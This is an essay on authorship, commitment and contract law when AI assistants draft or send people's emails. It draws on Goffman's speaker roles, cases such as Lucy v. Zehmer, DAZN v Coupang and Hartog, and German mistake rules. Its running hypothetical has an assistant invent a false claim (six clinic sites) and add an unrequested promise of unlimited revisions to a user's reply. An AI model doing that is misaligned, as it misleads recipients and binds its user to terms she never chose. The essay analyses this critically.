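# Who means and who agrees when an AI assistant drafts a person's messages

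## From a user's instruction to a sent message

An AI writing assistant is a program that composes, completes or rewrites text for a person. Several now work inside email programs, where the user types a line such as "decline politely" and gets back a finished letter. Researchers call this AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), define it as communication between people in which a program acts on behalf of one of them "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" in pursuit of that person's goals. This excludes talking to a chatbot for its own sake, because there is no second person to communicate with. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) still applies the term, to feedback for students and messages to parents.

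Using AI to write messages is common, though far from universal. YouGov surveyed 1,082 adult US citizens in April for *AI Usage* (2026), and 20% had used AI to write an email to someone. About two in five respondents used AI to write at all. Of these, 22% had used it to write whole documents or messages that they then edited and sent, and 14% had used it to write whole ones that they sent without editing. Those who didn't edit may still have read the draft before sending it.

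People use many of these emails to accept work, agree a price, apologise for a delay or describe their experience to a stranger, and the recipients act on what they read. If a program chose the words, it is an open question whose words they are and what they commit the sender to.

Suppose Maya, a freelance web designer, gets an email from a client offering £4,000 for a dental clinic's website, with delivery by 30 June. She tells her assistant, "say yes, sound keen". The assistant writes a reply that accepts the job. It adds an offer of "revisions until you are satisfied" and a claim that Maya has built six clinic sites, when she has built two. Maya skims the draft and sends it. The client answers, "Great, go ahead".

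### The stages of a message

Maya's instruction is four words long. It settles one thing, that she wants the job, and asks for a tone.

To turn four words into a letter, the assistant takes some of the missing content from the client's email, and a growing share can come from the user's other files. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) describes a drafting tool that can search a user's mailbox and online documents, insert what seems relevant, and imitate the style of the user's earlier emails. Google lists replying to customers and partners among its uses. In another of Google's examples, a one-line request for a quick status email to a manager becomes a full report with dates and budgets. This saves the user a lot of searching, but it also means that the draft contains facts the user never typed. A figure like Maya's six clinic sites might come from a misread file or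 be made up, and it would look the same in the draft as a correct one.

The user then reviews the draft, which is the only stage at which they can compare it with what they meant. Some people read closely and others hardly look, and experiments have studied this. Maya skims the draft. It is private and she can freely change it until she presses send, when it becomes a message from her to her client.

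The client then relies on the message. Hancock and colleagues note that senders often do not disclose their use of AI and that recipients presumably take the message for the sender's own work. The University of Michigan later reported two experiments with more than 1,300 US participants in which most people, including those who write with AI themselves, did not consider that a personal message might come from an AI. So Maya's client has no particular reason to wonder about the number six. The client sees an email from a designer with a good record who will keep revising until the site is right, and may well stop looking for anyone else.

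Most messages never reach the last stage, a dispute. When one does, say over a tenth round of revisions, the client has only the email, while Maya may also have kept her instruction to the assistant. The wording will probably not reveal who composed it. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) tested software that recognises writers by their style on old workplace emails by 20 people. The software identified the right writer for 71% of the original messages, but for only about 19% after an AI had rewritten them heavily for clarity and professionalism, although the meaning stayed close to the original. A colleague who knows the writer might do better than the software, but a client who has exchanged two emails with Maya would not.

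### Three ways of working

Assistants differ in how many of these stages they leave to the user. Hancock and colleagues classify them by, among other dimensions, magnitude (how much of the message the AI changes or creates) and autonomy (how much the AI does without the sender's supervision). As both increase, the user contributes less.

Suggested phrases are at the low end. The best-known kind is the smart reply, which Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, defines as a short, complete and plausible answer that a program offers to an incoming message to save the user time. In one of Wenker's examples, the incoming message asks whether the user has printed a document, and the program offers "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't". The program doesn't need information about whether the document was printed, because the user knows and chooses between yes and no. The user writes nothing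 but sees the whole text at a glance.

Researchers disagree about how much of a choice that is. Hancock and colleagues argue that users keep substantial agency because they can accept, ignore or change a suggestion. Wenker thinks this overstates users' agency, because people in a hurry tend to accept what the software offers, and the suggestions can prime them to send an answer they would not otherwise have given. That is a fair point about why people send what they send, but it casts less doubt on whether they know what they sent, since someone who taps "Yes, it's done" can hardly have missed what it says.

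Newer versions of the same feature overlap with the next way of working. In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced one-click replies that draw on the whole conversation and match the user's tone. The user can refine a reply before approving it.

Maya's email is a reviewed draft, a message that the assistant wrote and the user had the chance to read before sending, whether or not they did. The user supplies the gist and the assistant writes nearly all the text, so the user's control is mostly a veto, and people can veto only what they notice. Fortune (2026) reported an internal Google figure that 70% of business users of the drafting tool took its suggestion. This shows that people find the drafts good enough to use, but it doesn't measure how closely they read them first.

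The assistant writes and sends an unreviewed message itself, and the user sees the text afterwards or never. This is now an ordinary product setting. According to Anthropic's support page *Use Google Workspace connectors*, the company's assistant, Claude, can send, reply to and forward emails from a user's Gmail account. By default it asks for approval each time. In Auto mode it can send without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On team and business plans, the account's owner decides whether members may turn approvals off.

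When Anthropic announced the sending feature in August 2026, some users immediately disliked the idea. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* quotes one who worried that Claude would reveal their costs, or another client's intellectual property, in a reply to a client. The default setting addresses part of that worry, at least for people who read what they approve. But only one setting now separates a reviewed draft from an unreviewed message, and the same person may use both in a morning. If Maya's assistant had sent messages without review, she would have had no further part after telling it to "sound keen", and she might have first heard of her six clinic sites from the client.

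### Who speaks in a drafted message

The word "speaker" covers several roles, which the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) named in *Forms of Talk*. The animator utters the words. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say".

In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, and listeners assume so. Goffman points to exceptions. Someone who reads a deposition aloud animates someone else's text. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech live, the roles can fall to three people: the interpreter utters the words, a speechwriter wrote them, and the politician is committed to them. So it is not new for the author and the principal to be different people, and few people would excuse a minister from a pledge because a speechwriter drafted it.

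An AI draft also splits the author's role between the user and the assistant. Goffman's author chooses both what to express and how to phrase it. Maya chose to say yes and left the phrasing to the assistant, which then chose two more things to express. One of them, the revisions clause, is an added commitment, meaning a promise or concession that appears in the draft but not in the user's instruction. Maya partly authored the acceptance but did not author that clause at all.

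The principal's role also has two parts, since Goffman's principal is both the person whose beliefs the words report and the person whom they commit. Later summaries sometimes keep only the first part. *Footing* (Gill, 2023), an encyclopedia entry on Goffman's idea, defines the principal as the person whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the utterance expresses. The difference rarely shows in everyday talk, since people mostly commit themselves to what they believe and intend. But Maya does not believe that she has built six clinic sites, and she never decided to revise without limit. She is not the principal of either statement under Gill's definition, but she may be under Goffman's if sending the email was enough to commit her.

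Goffman adds that a principal speaks in some capacity, often as a member of a group or the holder of an office. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* describes the case of a teacher who sends parents an AI-drafted message. That teacher speaks for the school. Maya's case is simpler because she speaks for her own business and needs nobody else's approval.

The user loses more of these roles as the assistant does more of the work. A person who taps a suggested phrase sends it, stands behind it as its principal, and is partly its author because they chose it over the others. When the assistant writes a draft for the user to review, it takes over most of the authorship. When the message goes out unreviewed, the assistant also does the sending. The user is then only the principal, and never read that particular text or agreed to stand behind it.

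### Promising and asserting

Philosophers of language use the term "speech acts" for things people do by saying something. The two that matter most in Maya's email are promising, which means taking on an obligation to do something, and asserting, which means putting something forward as true. The revisions clause is a promise, and the statement about the six clinic sites is an assertion. Goffman gives a simple example of each. He labels "The job will be done by three o'clock" a commissive, a speech act that commits the speaker, and "The rain has started" a declarative.

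A promise can be sincere when Maya sends it and still be broken in June, whereas an assertion about the past is already true or false when she sends it, whatever she does later. To check the number, Maya can count her past projects, and an assistant with access to her files could perhaps count them for her. To check the promise, she has to ask herself whether she is willing to keep revising for a fixed £4,000, because her files don't record that.

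A sentence can perform either act without naming it. Goffman's sentence about the job does not contain the word "promise", and grammatically it could be a forecast. Goffman observes that listeners still commonly hear plain sentences like this as a direct expression of what the person uttering them believes or intends. Small qualifiers such as "I think" or "I hope" put some distance between the speaker and the claim, so "I hope to finish by 30 June" commits a designer to less than "You will have it by 30 June". An assistant told to sound keen can turn the first into the second while appearing to change only the tone. Something similar probably explains why Maya asked for a tone and also got a promise and a number in her email, since an eager designer might well offer unlimited revisions and mention a long record with clinics.

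### The legal questions

Contract law governs promises, and the law of misrepresentation covers false assertions that lead someone to enter a contract. Four legal terms come up throughout. An offer is a proposal of definite terms that commits the person making it as soon as the other side accepts. Acceptance is the other side's agreement to those terms. An agent is a person with power to act for someone else, the principal, and bind them.

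The words "principal" and "agent" can be confusing. Goffman takes "principal" from legal usage, but a principal in Goffman's sense may do all their own talking and have no agent. Computer scientists call many programs agents, and Hancock and colleagues compare the user and the AI to a principal and an agent because the user delegates work to the AI. The comparison describes that delegation well, but it does not give the assistant the legal status of an agent.

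It is not obvious which message completed the bargain, or on what terms. The client's email looks like an offer and Maya's reply like the acceptance, but her reply contains a term the client never proposed, and the client wrote "Great, go ahead" only after reading it. The first legal question is whether Maya and her client have a contract and, if they do, whether it obliges her to keep revising until the client is satisfied. That depends largely on what her words reasonably conveyed to the client, rather than on what she had in mind. The second is who is answerable for the false number, which Maya neither typed nor believed, if the client chose her because of it. The third is whether either answer would change if the assistant had sent Maya's reply on its own, before she had seen any of it.

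## When sending a draft makes a contract

Whether Maya owes her client endless revisions depends on the objective test. Under this test, English and American courts decide whether a person agreed by looking at what their words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the other side. The test is much older than email, and judges have recently applied it to some very casual messages.

### The objective test

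English lawyers usually cite *Smith v. Hughes*, a Queen's Bench case of 1871. A buyer agreed to buy oats that he assumed were old, but they were new. Mr Justice Blackburn said that two people who intend different terms generally have no contract, but he made an exception. If one person behaves so that a reasonable man would believe he was assenting to the other party's terms, and the other party enters the contract "upon that belief", the first person is bound as if he had intended to agree to those terms.

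People often leave out the requirement that the other party actually believed the sender was agreeing. *The "Common Will" of Offer and Acceptance*, an essay on Kant and contract law, quotes Blackburn with an ellipsis in place of the words that state it. Without those words, a recipient who knew the sender didn't mean a term could still enforce it because an outsider would have thought the sender meant it.

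Salnek (1974), in *The Objective Theory of Contract and the Rule in L'Estrange v. Graucob*, discusses J. R. Spencer's contrast between Blackburn's test and a "fly on the wall" theory, which Spencer attributed largely to the judge Lord Denning. On that theory, courts should interpret words as a reasonable eavesdropper would. Spencer imagined two immigrants with little English who agree on the sale of a "bull", both thinking the word means the female animal. The eavesdropper would hear them agree on the sale of a bull, which neither of them wants. Salnek agreed that the English cases don't support the eavesdropper theory, but doubted that anyone had seriously proposed it. He also saw nothing absurd in starting from the word "bull", provided that a court could grant relief afterwards.

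The Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals decided the best-known American case, *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in 1954. Open Casebook's *Contract Formation* reprints it. One night in December 1952, over drinks in A. H. Zehmer's restaurant, W. O. Lucy offered $50,000 for Zehmer's farm. Zehmer wrote out an agreement on the back of a restaurant bill. When Lucy pointed out that Mrs Zehmer had to sign too, Zehmer rewrote it with "We" in place of "I", and both Zehmers signed. Zehmer later said that it had been a joke and that he had whispered as much to his wife.

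The court ordered the Zehmers to sell. It held that "mental assent" is not necessary for a contract, and that a joke the other side can't detect makes no difference. But it also found that Lucy "actually" believed the sale was real and that the evidence warranted his belief. The next day he had arranged for his brother to take a half share, and the day after that he had hired a lawyer to examine the title. Other facts made his belief reasonable, such as the forty minutes of discussion and the rewritten document.

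Maya's instruction to her assistant is like Zehmer's whisper, because the client never heard it and saw only the finished email.

### Deals made in short messages

A contract can exist without a formal document. The leading recent English example is the Court of Appeal's *DAZN Limited v Coupang Corp* (2025). DAZN, a sports streaming company, held the broadcasting rights for football's 2025 Club World Cup. Coupang, an online retailer with its own streaming service, wanted to show the matches in South Korea. Coupang's head of sports, John Lee, negotiated mostly over WhatsApp with Andrea Radrizzani, a director of DAZN's ultimate parent company. Radrizzani first wanted more than $2 million but had come down to $1.7 million by 25 February.

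On 27 February Lee offered that sum by phone. The same evening his colleague Danny Kim emailed Radrizzani a "proposal" which "captures our intention" to acquire the rights. It listed the competition, the live and on-demand rights, the territory, the price, and Coupang's shared exclusivity with DAZN. Kim added that Coupang was "eager to move on to the contractual phase". On 3 March DAZN's Charles Ma replied by email that "we will accept Coupang Play's offer" and that DAZN would start drafting the contract.

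A day later Radrizzani told Lee that DAZN had received an offer of $3.5 million from someone else. Lee protested that the deal was final, and Radrizzani answered, "I know…leave it with me". By 12 March the rival bid had reached $4.5 million, and Coupang was still waiting for a draft contract. DAZN then argued in court that it had never made a contract with Coupang.

The judges held that Kim's email was the offer and Ma's was the acceptance. DAZN's lawyers argued that a statement of "intention" falls short of an offer, and that a "contractual phase" must come after the emails. Lord Justice Popplewell rejected this reading. He said that people in business often write loosely, and that courts should read their messages for substance and sense. Kim was also writing in a second language. Radrizzani had asked Lee for an "offer", and Ma had told Kim that his own email was meant "to formalise our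 acceptance". Popplewell thought the "contractual phase" most naturally meant the stage that would begin when DAZN accepted.

The planned formal document did not prevent a contract, because English law allows people to commit themselves now and write the long version later. Much depends on whether they have already agreed everything they regard as essential. Popplewell compared two earlier disputes. In *British Steel v Cleveland Bridge* the parties expected to use standard terms but had not settled whose, and the two sets differed widely on liability for defects and delay, so there was no contract. In *Immingham Storage v Clear* they had settled every significant term, and a promised "formal contract" was only paperwork. Lee's evidence, which DAZN did not contradict, was that he and Radrizzani had agreed all the essential terms. The two sides' later behaviour also suggested that they had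 a contract. Ma encouraged Coupang to start promoting the matches before any document existed, and when Lee mentioned legal action, Radrizzani replied, "I understand".

DAZN could have protected itself by writing "subject to contract" on its emails or drafts. The phrase means that neither side is bound until they sign a formal agreement. DAZN had used it in other negotiations. The Court of Appeal said that leaving it out is not decisive, but counted the omission against DAZN. A user who wants to keep negotiating without commitment needs those words, or something equally plain, in the draft. An assistant told only to "sound keen" has no reason to include them.

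Popplewell also gave weight to the form of Kim's message. It was the parties' first email about the deal, and it summarised the terms, which suggested that they were formalising what they had discussed. This should worry people who use drafting tools, because an assistant can easily turn a casual "yes, that price is fine" into a list of terms. The recipient then sees something very like an offer in what the user may think of as a friendly reply.

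English courts have found contracts in much less tidy messages. In *Jaevee Homes v Fincham*, Blest and Tulloch (2025) describe how the demolition contractor Steve Fincham asked a developer on WhatsApp, "Are we saying it's my job mate". Ben James, for the developer, answered "Yes", and then "Monthly applications", meaning monthly requests for payment. Nine days later Fincham received a formal subcontract for £248,000 plus VAT by email. He never replied, and began demolition a few days afterwards. The court held that the contract was the earlier exchange of emails and WhatsApp messages. The two sides had agreed the scope and the price, and did not need to agree how long the work would take, because the law implies a reasonable time. Legislation on construction contracts filled the gaps in the payment terms.

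In Canada, a thumbs-up emoji was enough to make a contract. CTV News' *Appeal dismissed in Sask. 'thumbs up' emoji case* reports that a representative of South West Terminal texted a farmer a photo of a signed contract in 2021, with the words "Please confirm flax contract". The farmer, Chris Achter, replied with a thumbs-up. According to the Colorado Lawyer's *Digital Age Shapes Modern Contract Law*, he later argued that he had only acknowledged receipt and expected a full agreement to follow.

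The judges disagreed, partly because of Achter's earlier dealings with the same buyer. Goldman explains in *Thumbs-Up Emoji Formed Binding Sales Contract in Canada* that Achter had concluded previous contracts by texting "looks good", "ok" or "yup". Saskatchewan's appeal court upheld damages of about 82,000 Canadian dollars by two votes to one. The dissenting judge accepted that a thumbs-up can signal agreement, but did not think it met the legal requirement of a signature. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in July 2025. Email programs suggest replies like "looks good", and a user with Achter's history who tapped one would have a hard time denying agreement on the grounds that the program had chosen the words.

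### Agreeing to words someone else chose

None of these decisions depended on who composed the message. Kim said that Lee had dictated the Coupang email to him, and DAZN did not argue that this stopped the email from being an offer. Courts even hold people to words they have never read.

Under what American lawyers call the duty to read, people who agree to a contract can't later use not having read it as an excuse, though nobody punishes them for not reading. In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted a California version of the rule, under which someone who outwardly assents to an agreement "cannot avoid a specific provision" by saying they did not read it.

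The English rule for signed documents comes from *L'Estrange v Graucob*, a 1934 case about a woman who signed an order form for a cigarette vending machine without reading the small print. A person who signs a contractual document accepts all its terms, with three exceptions that Salnek lists as fraud, misrepresentation and *non est factum*, an old and rarely successful plea that the document was fundamentally different from what the signer thought it was. Spencer found this too strict and wanted to add a defence for signers who had not agreed to the term. His argument has some appeal when a business hands a customer its own small print, but less in Maya's case, because the unread term came from her own side and the client had no part in writing it.

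Most contracts, including Maya's, need no signature, but English contracts for the sale of land do. A dispute over one land sale led to a ruling on text added by software, in *Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (County Court at Manchester, 2019). Neighbours beside Lake Windermere disagreed about access to a small plot with a jetty. Their solicitors settled the case by email, with one side agreeing to buy the plot for £175,000. The seller's solicitor hadn't typed his name at the end of the crucial email, because Microsoft Outlook added it automatically. The seller tried to get out of the deal, arguing that the email was unsigned.

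Judge Pearce held that the solicitor had signed the email. The test was whether the name was there to authenticate the message. Someone had deliberately set up the footer, the solicitor knew it would appear, and he had typed "Many thanks" above it. Pearce also noted that a recipient cannot tell whether the sender typed a name or the software inserted it.

Much of this reasoning fits an AI draft. Maya knew that her name would go out under the text, and her client could not see which parts she had written. But the solicitor knew what his footer said, while Maya had not noticed the revisions clause. *Neocleous* therefore supports treating the email as hers, but holding her to that clause also requires the duty to read.

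American legislation produces a similar result. Nearly every US state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9* reproduces UETA's rule on attribution, which determines whom a message counts as coming from. An electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the other side may prove that in any manner. The record's legal effect then depends on the context and surrounding circumstances. Maya pressed send, so the email was her act, and the ordinary objective test determines its effect as a contract.

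UETA also has rules for "electronic agents". The Maine Legislature's text defines these as automated means that act independently "without review or action by an individual". An assistant doesn't meet this definition when it drafts an email that Maya reviews and sends, so section 14 of the act, which covers contracts made by electronic agents, matters mainly for messages sent without review.

Snell (2026) writes that using AI in contracting and negotiation raises concerns about the "meeting of the minds" that a binding contract needs. That worry is reasonable where programs bargain with each other and nobody reads the result, but weaker where a person reviews the draft. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the court enforced a contract even though the seller said he had been joking.

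As of December 2026, no known court ruling has addressed whether a draft that an AI wrote and a user reviewed binds the user. Any answer about Maya is therefore a prediction from older cases, but a fairly safe one, because a court would have to invent an exception to excuse her merely because software chose the phrase.

Maya's instruction could still turn up in court. Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes a March 2026 Delaware decision in which the judge found that a chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance to breach a $500 million acquisition agreement. That case was about breaking a contract rather than making one. The client never saw Maya's instruction to "say yes, sound keen". In a dispute over revisions, it would prove that she never asked for the clause, but also that she wanted to accept the job.

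### When the recipient suspects an AI

If the client recognises the style and is fairly sure that an assistant wrote Maya's email, this probably changes nothing. The client can believe both that a program chose the words and that Maya stands behind them, much as people do when a secretary or lawyer obviously wrote a company director's letter. Under Blackburn's test, the client only needs to believe that Maya was agreeing.

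It would be different if the client had known that Maya was not agreeing. In Spencer's summary of the English rule, which Salnek sets out, apparent consent does not bind a person if the other side knew that the person did not actually agree. Elsewhere Spencer includes cases where the other side ought to have known, which is where the law of mistake begins. Signs of AI drafting could then be part of the evidence of what the client ought to have known. If Maya's email had contained an unfilled placeholder for the number of revisions, or had quoted £400 for a £4,000 job, the client would have had good reason to ask whether she meant it. The same would be true if Maya had said on the phone that she never does more than three rounds. An offer of revisions until the client is satisfied is generous, but designers do sometimes make it, and nothing else in the email suggested an error.

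The answer could change if people came to expect assistants to pad an acceptance with promises that nobody intended. What a reasonable person infers from a message depends on what people generally know, so a reasonable client might then stop taking such promises at face value. Participants in the Michigan experiments showed little suspicion, which suggests that this change is some way off. Courts would also have a good reason to resist it, since senders could otherwise win work with lavish AI-written promises and disown them later.

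A line at the bottom saying "drafted with AI" would not help Maya much either, because the client would learn who chose the words but not whether she means them. Writing "Nothing in this email is binding until we sign a contract" would make clear that she isn't committing to anything yet, and it would work equally well if she had typed every word herself.

### Emails that nobody opened

Assistants also handle incoming messages, which can create obligations for the people who receive them. In the Ninth Circuit case *Rickes v. Thermo Fisher Scientific, Inc* (2026), the company had sent Scott Rickes, an employee in California, four emails in 2019 about an arbitration agreement. Arbitration is a private process that replaces a court case. Employees had forty-five days to opt out. Rickes did nothing and kept working. When he later sued for age discrimination, the company said he had agreed to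 arbitrate.

The judges ruled for Rickes in August. The company's records did not show that he had viewed the emails, clicked the link or otherwise dealt with the agreement, and silence alone is not assent under California law. *Can Unread Emails Trigger Arbitration?* (Overley, 2026) reports that the judges repeatedly questioned at the hearing why no one had asked Rickes whether he saw the emails.

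Five months earlier, a different panel of the same court had reached the opposite result in *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile*. Tile, which makes tracking devices, had emailed its users new terms and told them that using its app after a certain date would count as agreement. One user found the email in her spam folder months later, and another never knew of it. Both went on to use the app. The Ninth Circuit held that a clearly labelled email to the address they had registered gave them enough notice, and that opening the app showed assent. The judges added that Tile could also have used a pop-up notice, and that a mass email will not always be enough.

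Neither decision is binding precedent, and the difference between them is small, since all three people carried on much as before. The Tile users had at least accepted earlier versions of the terms and then did the specific thing that the email described as agreement, while Rickes only stayed in his job.

An assistant that reads the inbox could make it harder to tell what the user has seen. If it opens an email and follows the link to write a summary, the sender's logs may show a view and a click, which is the evidence that Thermo Fisher lacked. It is unsettled whether that counts as the user's own viewing. A company could argue under section 9 of UETA that a user who told a program to read everything had acted through it. The user could reply that the company's log records only what a program did and doesn't show what any person saw.

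The summary may matter more. If it mentions new arbitration terms and a deadline for opting out, the user can no longer honestly say what Rickes said. Reading the terms would still not amount to agreeing to them, although the judges in *Rickes* included undisputed receipt and review of an agreement among the facts that had shown assent in other cases. If the summary leaves the terms out, the user is in roughly the position of the Tile customer who never saw the email. She lost because the court looked at how Tile had presented the notice and at what she did next. A court is unlikely to hold the summary's omission against a sender whose notice was clear.

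Automatic polite replies carry a separate risk. In one of the cases Thermo Fisher relied on, an employee had signed an acknowledgment that he had received the arbitration agreement. An assistant that answers routine mail with "Received, thank you" could supply a similar acknowledgment without the user knowing there was anything to acknowledge.

### What Maya agreed to

An acceptance has to be unqualified, so DAZN tried to show that Ma's email was qualified. The revisions clause in Maya's reply is a qualification. Under the ordinary common-law rule, a reply that changes the terms of an offer is a counter-offer, which rejects the original offer and replaces it with a new one. American law relaxes this rule for sales of goods, but Maya is selling a service.

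So the client's first email was probably the offer, and Maya's reply was probably a counter-offer to build the site for £4,000 by 30 June, with revisions until the client is satisfied. The client accepted it by replying "Great, go ahead", which made a contract on the terms in Maya's email, including the one her assistant added. Until the client answered, she could have withdrawn the counter-offer with a second email.

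The client's first message may have been only an enquiry, in which case Maya's reply was the first offer and the result is the same. A court might also say that Maya accepted at once and added a promise, since the clause benefits only the client. English and American courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, and she could argue that the client gave nothing for this one. But the promise arrived in the same email as her acceptance, and the client gave the go-ahead only after receiving it, so she would find it hard to separate the promise from the acceptance.

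She has a better argument about what the clause means. "Until you are satisfied" might give the client the final say on everything, or it might require revisions only until a reasonable client would be content with the site they had agreed on. The second meaning makes more sense in a fixed-price job, and a court that reads business emails for their substance could well prefer it. Maya would still owe more revisions than she meant to offer, but she could probably refuse a tenth round unrelated to the original brief.

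The client may have skimmed the email too. A client who never noticed the revisions clause did not, strictly speaking, rely on a belief that Maya had agreed to it, so Blackburn's wording gives Maya an argument against being bound by it. The argument is weak, because people regularly accept terms they haven't read, and a court would probably treat "go ahead" as a yes to the whole email. Maya would not have this argument if the client's reply had mentioned the revisions.

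## When a sender can escape words they did not mean

Contract law sometimes releases people from words they sent by mistake. If the revisions clause is part of Maya's contract, she needs one of these exceptions to escape it. In England and the US, most of them depend on what the client knew or how careful Maya was. German law gives more weight to what she meant, but she may have to compensate the client for losses from relying on her words.

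### Errors the other side should have spotted

The leading English case is *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939). The sellers had discussed a sale of 30,000 Argentine hare skins at a price per piece, as was usual in the trade, but their offer stated the price per pound. A skin was worth about a third as much as a pound of skins, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. He accepted the offer, but the court held there was no contract, because he must have known it was a mistake. There is also no contract if the person accepting "really ought to have known" of the mistake.

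This relief covers mistakes about the terms of the contract or the identity of the other party. It doesn't cover mistakes about the surrounding facts, according to Hall Ellis' *Types of Mistake*, a barrister's guide. If Maya had seen the clause and underestimated the work it would involve, she would have no case. She didn't know the clause was there, which is a mistake about terms, but her client had no reason to suspect an error, so the rule doesn't help her. Even if it did, she could end up with no contract at all, as the hare-skin sellers did, and she would like to keep the job.

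The rule helps a sender more with a wrong number, such as a £400 quote for a £4,000 job, than with a generous promise. vLex's *Hartog v Colin & Shields* lists later uses of the rule, including for mistaken offers to settle a lawsuit.

### American relief for one-sided mistakes

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. Section 153 lets a party cancel a contract over their own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake makes the exchange materially worse for them. They must also show either that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (roughly, grossly unfair). According to the law review article *Unilateral Mistake*, the original Restatement virtually excluded cancellation when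 only one party was mistaken.

The more favourably a court reads the clause for Maya, the weaker her plea of unfairness becomes. Unlimited revisions for £4,000 sound grossly unfair, but if a court decided that "until you are satisfied" means until a reasonable client would be satisfied, she would merely have a less profitable job. She may not get that reading, though. Under section 206 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, courts generally prefer the reasonable meaning that goes against whoever supplied the words, which here means Maya rather than her client.

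A party who took the risk of a mistake gets no relief, even if the mistake is serious. Under section 154, people take that risk if they know their knowledge of the relevant facts is limited but treat it as sufficient, which lawyers call conscious ignorance. The American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017) describes a 2015 case in which Nevada's Supreme Court adopted the rule and refused to let a developer cancel a multimillion-dollar purchase of undeveloped land, because the developer had borne the risk of the mistake.

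People who skim a draft usually know they have only skimmed it, so the client could say that Maya knowingly took a risk. She could reply that she mistakenly thought she had seen enough to know what the email said. A court might accept that from someone who read most of the text, but it would be much harder to persuade if the user had pressed send without looking at the draft.

Section 157 seems to help careless people, since failing to discover the facts does not bar relief unless it amounts to bad faith or a breach of reasonable standards of fair dealing. But under the duty to read, courts are much less forgiving of people who don't read a document. In a Missouri case described in Consumer Law and Practice's *Section 22 Mistake* (2010), someone who signed away a legal claim, believing the paper was a receipt, lost the case.

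The Institute's commentary reconciles the two positions by limiting section 157's leniency about unread documents to reformation, in which a court corrects a document that fails to record what the parties had already agreed. According to *On the Nature of Being Mistaken in Contract*, an article by the law firm Weil, reformation can correct a scrivener's error, which is a slip by whoever wrote up the agreement. An assistant could easily make one. If Maya and her client had agreed by phone on three rounds of revisions, and the assistant had written "until you are satisfied", she could ask a court to put the three rounds back. But they never discussed revisions, so there is no earlier agreement to restore.

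### Signing the wrong document

In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), the House of Lords set the modern limits of *non est factum*, the plea that a signed document was fundamentally different from what the signer thought. Rose Gallie, a 78-year-old widow, had broken her glasses and signed a document without reading it. She believed it gave her house to her nephew, but it transferred the house to his business associate, who mortgaged it to a building society.

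The judges held that the document was valid. Gallie had meant to part with the house so that her nephew could raise money on it, and the document she signed was not different enough from the one she had in mind. The judges also refused to let careless signers use the plea. It mainly protects people who cannot understand a document because of blindness, illiteracy or some other incapacity, and even they must take whatever care they can.

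Maya can't meet this test, because her case is weaker than Gallie's, and Gallie failed. She wanted to send an email accepting a web design job, and she did. The extra clause was in plain English, and she could have read it in a few seconds.

### Messages altered on the way

Telegraph clerks sometimes changed a message without the sender knowing. In the English case *Henkel v Pape* (1870), a customer who had asked about buying up to fifty rifles telegraphed an order for three. The clerk sent "the rifles" instead of "three rifles", so the seller shipped fifty. The court held that the customer had to pay for only three, because the telegraph office had authority to transmit only the message he gave it.

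An American court took the opposite view in *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887). A seller in Maine offered laths, thin strips of wood used in building, at "two ten", meaning $2.10 per thousand. The telegraph company left out "ten", and the buyer accepted at $2.00. The court thought that whoever chose the telegraph, rather than the other party, should bear the loss and could then try to recover it from the telegraph company.

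Section 120 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*) lets a sender cancel a declaration if the "person or facility" used to communicate it transmitted it incorrectly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the same idea to software in 2005, in a case that Ackermann (2013) discusses. An employee had entered a price of €2,650 for a laptop into the seller's system, but faulty software changed it to €245 on the website. The court let the seller cancel the sale. Ackermann thinks courts and scholars have neglected the underlying question of what happens when a helper on the sender's side, rather than the sender, makes the mistake.

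That describes Maya's problem well, but the transmission cases still don't fit it, because her client received exactly the email she sent. Even if we treat her four-word instruction as the real message, her assistant differs from the clerk in *Henkel*, who never showed the customer the altered telegram for approval.

### Paying to withdraw under German law

German law gives Maya her best chance. Under section 119 of the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, a person can avoid (cancel) a declaration if they were mistaken about its content or did not intend to make one with that content at all. They must also show that they wouldn't have made it if they had known the facts and considered them sensibly. It doesn't matter whether the client knew of the mistake. Mistakes about a declaration's meaning and slips of the tongue or pen count, but mistaken reasons for making it usually don't, as a teaching chart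 from the University of Trier shows.

German courts generally hold someone to a document they signed unread with no idea of its contents, because that person had no false belief to correct. They are more willing to release someone who had a definite but wrong idea of what it said. Maya has a reasonable argument for release, because she believed the email was only an enthusiastic yes.

If Maya avoided the declaration, section 122 would require her to compensate the client for losses caused by trusting it, though never for more than the client would have gained if it had been valid. If the client had turned away another designer and now had to pay that designer £300 more, Maya might owe the £300. She would owe nothing if the client had known of her mistake or had carelessly missed it. Avoidance could also end the whole contract, because under section 139 the rest survives only if the parties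 would presumably have made it without the void part. The client might say that it chose her because of the revisions.

She would also have to act quickly. A 1984 German Federal Court case about a savings bank was decided on this point (Bundesgerichtshof, *BGHZ 91, 324*). The bank had written to a manufacturer of steel buildings that it had taken on a guarantee of 150,000 marks for one of the manufacturer's customers. The bank's staff thought they were only reporting an existing guarantee, but none existed. The manufacturer took the letter as an offer of security and accepted it. When the customer failed to pay, the manufacturer claimed the money from the bank.

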